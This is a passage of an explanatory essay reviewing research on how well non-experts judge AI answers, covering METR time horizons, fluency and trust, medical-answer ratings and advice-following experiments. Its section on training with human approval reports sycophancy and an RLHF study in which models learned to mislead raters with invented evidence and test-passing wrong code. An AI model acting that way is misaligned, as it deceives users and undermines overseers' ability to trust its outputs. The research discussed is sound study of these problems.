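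Reliability also varies between broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers can find those mistakes because they know the subject.

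### How users respond to mistakes and reputations

A user who sees an AI system fail at something simple could conclude that its abilities don't follow the human pattern and trust it less everywhere. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, which the researchers had placed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you.

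More errors led to lower bids, as expected. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids depended little on which diagrams the tool had failed on. Participants who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about five cents, so they could have missed a real effect of a cent or two.

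The bids also differed surprisingly little between the two groups. The group that saw the tool succeed 90% of the time in the demonstration bid 27 cents, which implies a 54% chance of success for someone indifferent to risk. The group that saw it succeed 50% of the time bid 21 cents, which implies 42%. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so some of their caution may have come from doubts about their own ability to do so.

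Jaggedness did bother people in some ways. Failures on simple diagrams reduced participants' stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them, and in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The errors also followed a pattern that was easy to spot, because the tool failed on either all the simplest diagrams or all the most complex ones. A chatbot's mistakes rarely follow such a clear pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends both on whether a tool's limits match what the user expected and on how clearly the user can see them. Their experiment varied the first and kept the second fairly constant. Even in this experiment, someone who had learned the pattern should have bid low on some diagrams and high on others, which average bids cannot show.

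Users also start with beliefs about a model that don't come from its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a web page introducing the model, but for two thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. All participants then used their model to reproduce an image, write a message applying for a sales job and make up funny acronyms.

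People who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who had read about a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The change in a person's rating was not significantly related to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two scales). It was much more closely related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

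Quality is hard to measure in tasks like these, and noisy grades could hide a real relationship. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, although the human raters agreed with one another no better. The grades did distinguish the stronger models from the weaker ones, so they were not pure noise. Participants also rated usefulness and intelligence in general, so their ratings don't show how well they would have predicted particular failures. But the study gives reason to doubt that an hour or so of use will correct a user's first impression, especially when the user can't check the answers.

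### What a model can do and what it does dependably

Announcements of new models usually describe the hardest things they can do, but for someone who relies on a model, it is more useful to know how hard a task can be before failures become common. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes both kinds of figure for the same models, mostly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's difficulty is measured by how long skilled people need to do it. METR then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Both horizons refer to the time people need for the task, not the time the model takes.

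In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond the range where it considers its measurements reliable. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The 50% horizon is therefore at least five times the 80% horizon for the same model on the same tasks.

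A rough calculation shows what this means for someone deciding whether to hand over a task. Assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{k}}$$

where *h*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon. Putting in 16 hours for *h*<sub>50</sub> and 3.1 hours for the 80% horizon gives a *k* of about 0.84. An eight-hour task would then have a chance of about 64%. For a chance of 99%, the task would have to be one that takes a person about four minutes. That last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort it. But the general shape is clear enough: as the required reliability goes up, the length of task that meets it falls steeply.

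The exact numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that earlier Anthropic model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's range of plausible values for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

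A model with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR found something in between for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the others. Much of the failure was therefore consistent and could in principle be predicted. But users can't tell from a task's length which group it belongs to, and running the model again wouldn't help someone who couldn't recognise a failure.

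### Whether better models remove the problem

The simplest reply to all this is that models keep improving. A model that answered every question correctly would have no limits for users to misjudge, and each improvement brings models a little closer to that. The case for this is strong. When a model makes fewer mistakes on a fixed set of questions, users have fewer chances to follow a wrong answer. In the environmental science experiment, the strongest configuration rarely fell for the traps. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

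Yet as models become dependable on longer tasks, the boundary between dependable and undependable tasks does not necessarily become sharper. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and says the trend for the 80% horizon is very similar. If both double at the same pace, a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours becomes one with horizons of 6 and 32 hours. It can now do six-hour tasks as dependably as it used to do three-hour ones, but the range of task lengths at which it succeeds between 50% and 80% of the time has grown from 13 hours to 26.

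The questions users ask also change when the model does, a dependence Vafa and colleagues write as *h*(*x*|*f*), where *f* is the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and a user asks 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. The model answers 85 of the 100 correctly. A new model gets 96% and 60% right, which encourages the user to ask 50 of each, and the total falls to 78. The new model is better at both kinds of question, and the user may well gain from asking more hard ones, but they now get 22 wrong answers instead of 15. If they still expect 85% of the answers to be right, they will rely on the model too much.

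It is hard to say how much this happens in practice. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its success rates depend partly on which tasks employees give to agents, and that employees may have changed the mix as the models improved. Employees may have started assigning harder tasks, in which case the agents have improved more than the figures show, or they may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The second would be encouraging evidence about human generalization, but only for experts who see the results of their choices every day.

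Progress is also harder on tasks whose results a program can't check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who trusts a model's judgement because it codes well would be making the same kind of mistake as the user of Model 2.

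In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark figures greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These numbers aren't directly comparable with METR's, because specialists do familiar tasks much faster than the outsiders who time METR's tasks, and employees' requests are often vague. After allowing for some of these differences, Naam still finds a gap of more than thirtyfold. Even if he is wrong by a large factor, a published time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular user's task.

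Rarer mistakes are also harder to learn from. Suppose a user asks twenty questions they already know the answers to, so they can recognise every error. If the model is wrong one time in ten, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the chance is 18%, so most users would see no errors and learn nothing about where the model fails. The second model would still be much better for ordinary questions, but for a decision where one mistake in a hundred is too many, its users would have less experience to help them judge when to get a second opinion.

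Better models are more certain to reduce the harm from misjudging a system's limits than to make those limits easier to see. A tool doesn't have to be perfect or resemble a person for people to know its limits. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is far better than any human at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else. People rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect. A calculator also can't answer a question about a headache, whereas a chatbot will usually produce a well-written reply whether or not it can answer reliably.

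## Why fluent text says little about accuracy

Fluency, meaning how smooth, well organised and easy to read a text is, used to be some evidence that the writer knew the subject. Explaining pension rules clearly, for example, takes time and is usually hard for someone who doesn't know them. Fluency was always limited evidence, because some ignorant people write beautifully and some experts write badly. Language models have made it much weaker evidence, but readers still seem to rely on it.

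### Why easy text seems true

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean something slightly different, the ease a person feels when taking something in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which this feeling affected what people believed. In the classic experiment, from 1977, participants rated how true a set of statements were. In a later session they rated another set, half of it repeated from the first, and judged the repeated statements more likely to be true than the new ones. In another experiment, researchers told participants that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. Participants were later more likely to accept statements from the "false" voice than statements they had never heard.

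Other things that make a statement easier to take in can have the same effect. People accepted statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" more often when the words stood out strongly from the background, and they found proverbs more convincing when they rhymed. However, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, the effect of repetition is very robust, but results for visual contrast are mixed. These experiments also used single sentences, so applying them to a chatbot's whole answer is an extrapolation.

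People probably trust text that is easy to read because doing so has usually served them well, but they can learn to do the opposite. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, with all the false ones in easy-to-read colours. Afterwards, the participants were more likely to believe statements that were hard to read. They could learn this because they knew which of the first statements were false. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject rarely find out which of its fluent answers were wrong.

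### What writing used to cost

Economists explain the old value of good writing by the effort it took. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an employer who can't observe ability can still learn about it from anything that able workers find easier to produce. If a good application letter takes a capable person an hour and an incapable one a week, most good letters will come from capable people. Once a program can write the letter for anyone in seconds, a good letter no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

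Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure the time spent on it. Before chatbots became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

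Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before chatbots, so they are not an observed change. The study also measured tailoring and ability rather than polish and truth, but it does show that a feature of text lost its value as evidence when it became easy to produce.

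The employers adjusted, perhaps because they could see how the jobs turned out. Chatbot users often get less feedback. Someone whose headache goes away after a chatbot recommends rest has learned little about whether the advice was sound.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the change matters. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right before the reader considers its style. Let *h* be the share of right answers that are polished, and *f* the share of wrong answers that are polished. Then

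$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. Both writers start with a 70% chance of being right.

| | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that are polished (*h*) | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that are polished (*f*) | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that a polished answer is right | 86% | 71% |
| Chance that an unpolished answer is right | 40% | 48% |

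The ratio of *h* to *f* determines how informative polish is. It is about 2.7 for the human and 1.03 for the model, so polish should raise a reader's confidence in the human's answer by 16 percentage points, but in the model's by only about one. Someone who treats the model's polish like a person's will be about 15 points too confident. A reader who ranked answers by polish alone would get an AUC of 0.75 for the human and 0.515 for the model, where 0.5 is guessing.

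An unpolished answer from the model would be a useful warning, but only about 3% of its answers are unpolished, and 95% of its wrong answers are polished.

A polished answer can still be likely to be right. If a model gets 95% of questions right, about 95% of its polished answers will be right too. But the reader has to learn that figure from the model's record, because the prose could look the same if the figure were 70%.

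### How readers rate inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether wrong answers look as good as right ones in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. They took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

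One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". The reply sounds prudent, and a reader without medical knowledge would see nothing wrong with it.

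The researchers ran three experiments, each with 100 members of the public. Every participant read ten answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

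| Participants' rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers scored slightly, but not significantly, above the doctors' answers on every measure here. Participants rated the accurate AI answers higher than the inaccurate ones, so they may have noticed a difference, but they still called 87% of the inaccurate answers valid.

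The comparison with doctors needs care. The doctors' forum replies could be hurried and full of typing errors, and participants reported understanding them less well than the model's. Participants may therefore have rated the doctors lower because of their writing, which fits the idea that readers reward fluency. "Low accuracy" was also a broad category, which included answers that three physicians said might be accurate and the fourth said were accurate.

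The grades that defined "low accuracy" may also be biased, because the physicians who gave them knew that a model had written the answers. Six other physicians rated the doctors' and the model's answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three of the original four, who knew the source, rated the model's answers lower on all three measures. These were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. If distrust of AI lowered some of the grades that defined "low accuracy", the public made less of a mistake than it seems. But the physicians who didn't know the source may also have missed errors because the text read well.

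GPT-3 is old, but a newer study suggests readers still have the same difficulty. For *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote false academic summaries, with inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to true ones in length and tone. They asked 81 people without expertise in the subjects to rate summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without labels, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not significant. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". However, all the unlabelled true summaries were about quantum computing and all the unlabelled false ones about silk or matcha, so the topics may have affected the ratings. Since the researchers wrote the false summaries to be convincing, the result also doesn't show how often a chatbot's own errors are this hard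 to spot.

Asking people to judge accuracy separately from style may not solve the problem. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had evaluators assess answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Each round changed both the tasks and the scoring method, so the study can't show whether density, tiredness or the new scoring forms caused this shift. Length can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the explanations were no more accurate.

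### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings, so these mistakes can affect the models too. Suppose a model is right with probability *q*, and raters approve of a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

$$q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

If a model is right half the time, and raters approve of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. Raising its accuracy to 75% would raise its approval rate to 70%. The approval rate would also rise to 70% if accuracy stayed at 50% but the wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve of 60% of them. Training that uses only the approval rate rewards both changes equally.

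Language models are known to be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the research. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Cheng and colleagues found that models would support either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. When a chatbot agrees with a non-expert's theory, its agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the chatbot might also have agreed with the opposite theory.

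Training on approval might also make factual errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five paid readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

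The researchers trained the reading model once with ratings of similar answers and once with general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
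|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one option and then chose the other, which readers noticed easily. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests that students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

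A later re-examination has considerably weakened this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the passages, so it could score only how good an argument sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

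Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for only one of the three versions, the one trained on general preferences, and switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read whole passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

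The increases that Wen and colleagues found are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. Their reading experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, so the model can earn rewards only by sounding right. With the full passages available, the model could also earn rewards by learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Liang and colleagues, which found that RLHF made models favour plausible rhetoric and misleading uses of true statements.

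### When fluency still carries information

Reber and Unkelbach defend processing fluency as a guide to truth. They argue that people process a statement more easily when they have met it before, so if most of the statements they meet are true, those that are easier to process are more likely to be true. This may partly apply to chatbots, because models tend to reproduce common claims, and a claim that sounds familiar because many good sources have made it is more likely to be true than one that no source has made.

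People seem unable to tell why a sentence feels easy to read. It may be because the content is familiar or because a chatbot has phrased it well, and only familiarity has much to do with truth. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) found that truth can itself make information feel easier to process. But the effect depended on what people believed to be true, so it can't help someone who has no idea whether an answer is true.

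Good writing is still better evidence when a person produced it without help, as in a supervised exam. Even without knowing the subject, readers can notice when a model's answer contradicts itself, defends one option and then chooses another, or cites irrelevant evidence. These flaws are good reasons to doubt an answer, but their absence is only a weak reason to trust it. In the Oxford study, anyone could see that the phone number the chatbot gave was missing digits, but an invented number with all its digits would have looked fine until someone dialled it.

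## How well non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones

Even when an answer's style gives no clue, readers can sometimes catch a mistake by thinking about the content. Four studies give an idea of how often. Depending on the study, participants estimated the chance that an answer was right, decided whether to follow advice, decided whether to answer at all, or worked out a diagnosis with a chatbot. Where a comparison is possible, they usually accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but seldom by much.

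### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

In the simplest task, Steyvers and colleagues had each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which users normally don't see. For an exam question, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer, relative to the other three letters. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

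| Model | Participants' AUC | AUC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so participants did only a little better than chance. The models had much more information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Participants who expected to get more than half the questions in a subject right had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the others, but there was no good evidence that this difference was real.

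Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of questions from each level of the models' internal confidence, and the three models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone who expected 75% because they were used to that accuracy would look badly overconfident here, but might be about right on an ordinary set of questions. This problem affects the AUC less, because the AUC doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

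In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the opening phrase. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

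Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the opening phrase matched the model's internal confidence. They went back through the estimates they had collected and kept only those where the phrase happened to match. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination were both better than with the models' normal explanations. The result is promising, but they did not build a chatbot that always writes this way, and people might treat such phrases differently after using one for a few weeks.

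### Why better judgement did not produce better answers

Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answers. Their answers were no more accurate when the phrases matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues explain that participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it.

A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to replace one. Suppose a question has four options and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. The other three share the remaining 1 − *p*, so a person who switches to one of them blindly is right with probability

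$$\frac{1-p}{3}$$

If a model's answer to a four-option question has probability *p* of being right, switching at random to one of the other three options has a (1 − *p*)/3 chance of being right. Switching therefore improves the odds only when *p* is below one quarter. An answer with a 40% chance of being right is probably wrong, but a random switch has only a 20% chance. Since the model has already picked the option it rates highest, people with no knowledge of the subject should nearly always keep its answer, even when they rightly distrust it.

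Participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. The model had been right in 39% of the cases where they changed its answer, compared with about 50% overall, so they tended to change answers that were more likely to be wrong. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time. So recognising a doubtful answer helps non-experts mainly when they can do something other than give their own answer, such as look it up, ask someone or leave the question open.

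### Following advice that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people use advice they are free to ignore. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. For each puzzle, participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

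In the first of three experiments, 238 people had access to the chat and 121 did not. Those with access opened it for just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Having the chat also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people whose chat gave more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

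Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The rates at which participants followed the AI can't establish this on their own. The AI's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and participants without the chat got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have thought about it and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

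Participants were also slightly better off with this unreliable assistant than without it. An even mix of right and faulty advice gives an average of about 51% solved, compared with 46% alone. If people behaved the same way whatever the assistant's record, and it was set to be right on a share *q* of the puzzles, they would solve

$$71.0\,q+31.5\,(1-q)\ \text{per cent}$$

which exceeds 45.8% once *q* is above about 36%. Following most of what such an assistant says can therefore be a reasonable policy for someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. They would still lose every time it was wrong.

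### When nearly every answer is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed the benefit of AI advice by choosing questions their model nearly always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as which car Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota Aygo, but the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, said it was a Fiat 500 and added that the car was part of her "practical and resourceful nature".

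The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. In the first, they could question the model live. About a tenth of those requests failed, so the researchers showed prerecorded answers in later experiments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. The figures here are for participants who had no money at stake.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
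|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | not given | not given |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | not given | not given |
| 2, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, without ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, advice always shown | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Overall, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Experiment 2, participants' average confidence without the AI was 30 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so on the whole they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. With the AI, their average confidence was 76, but they were right 10% of the time.

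Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots mostly right about films has a decent reason to prefer the chatbot's answer to a vague memory, and the researchers had picked questions on which this reasoning would fail. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If it does, that would often be an improvement, since people would be giving a correct answer instead of saying they don't know.

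The scoring may also have widened the gap. The answer key accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for a turtle's colour. A vague guess could count as right, while a participant who copied "Fiat 500" presumably scored nothing. This probably doesn't explain a fall of two thirds, but it is a reason not to read 27.5% as the share of details people remembered.

The experiment can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, because all the advice in it was wrong. It does show that participants rarely declined once an answer was on the screen, even though declining is the only good option a non-expert has when an answer is doubtful.

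### Where the diagnosis got lost

Conversations about health add another difficulty, because the person has to supply the facts as well as judge the reply. In the Oxford medical study, Bean and colleagues used four physicians' lists of relevant conditions to measure how often one came up at each stage. The 1,298 participants gave 600 responses in each of four groups, three with a chatbot and one without.

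| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average fell from 94.9% in the first stage to about 69% in the second. This drop of roughly 26 percentage points came before participants had a relevant diagnosis to accept or reject, and the average fell by at least another 34 points afterwards.

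Missing information accounts for part of the first loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model wrote about a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail.

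The second loss happened when participants chose from the model's suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the physicians' lists. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have scored about 34%, so the participants' own judgement seems to have added very little.

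Participants could have scored much higher, about 69%, by copying down every condition the model mentioned, which requires no medical judgement. The question asked for all the conditions they considered relevant, and the researchers did not deduct anything for wrong ones. Participants had no reason to know this, and some may have noticed a serious condition but left it out because it seemed unlikely. Their scores therefore reflect how they understood the question as well as what they believed.

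Overreliance doesn't describe much of this well. Trusting the model less would not have helped the person who didn't say where the pain was, and the person who dropped a correct suggestion trusted it too little. Bean and colleagues also found that some people coped well. One participant held back a symptom to use as a test of the conditions that the model suggested. Another, whose scenario was a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it to a correct conclusion.

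The group without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home. They mostly used a search engine, and often the website of Britain's National Health Service. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that they named one a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the scenario was. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the group without a chatbot to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

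### The studies on a common scale

These experiments report different quantities, but most of them can go on one scale. When people make a yes-or-no decision to follow an answer, the AUC has a simple form. Let *a* be the share of right answers they follow and *b* the share of wrong ones. For a random pair of a right and a wrong answer, the chance that they follow only the right one is *a*(1 − *b*), and a pair that they treat alike counts as one half. The total comes to

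$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

The values in the last column come from this formula, not from the studies themselves.

| Situation | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam questions | 86% | 78% | 0.54 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.56 |
| Shaw and Nave, second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.53 |
| Shaw and Nave, second, 30 seconds a puzzle | 67% | 72% | 0.48 |
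| Shaw and Nave, third, no reward | 88% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Shaw and Nave, third, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 0.67 |
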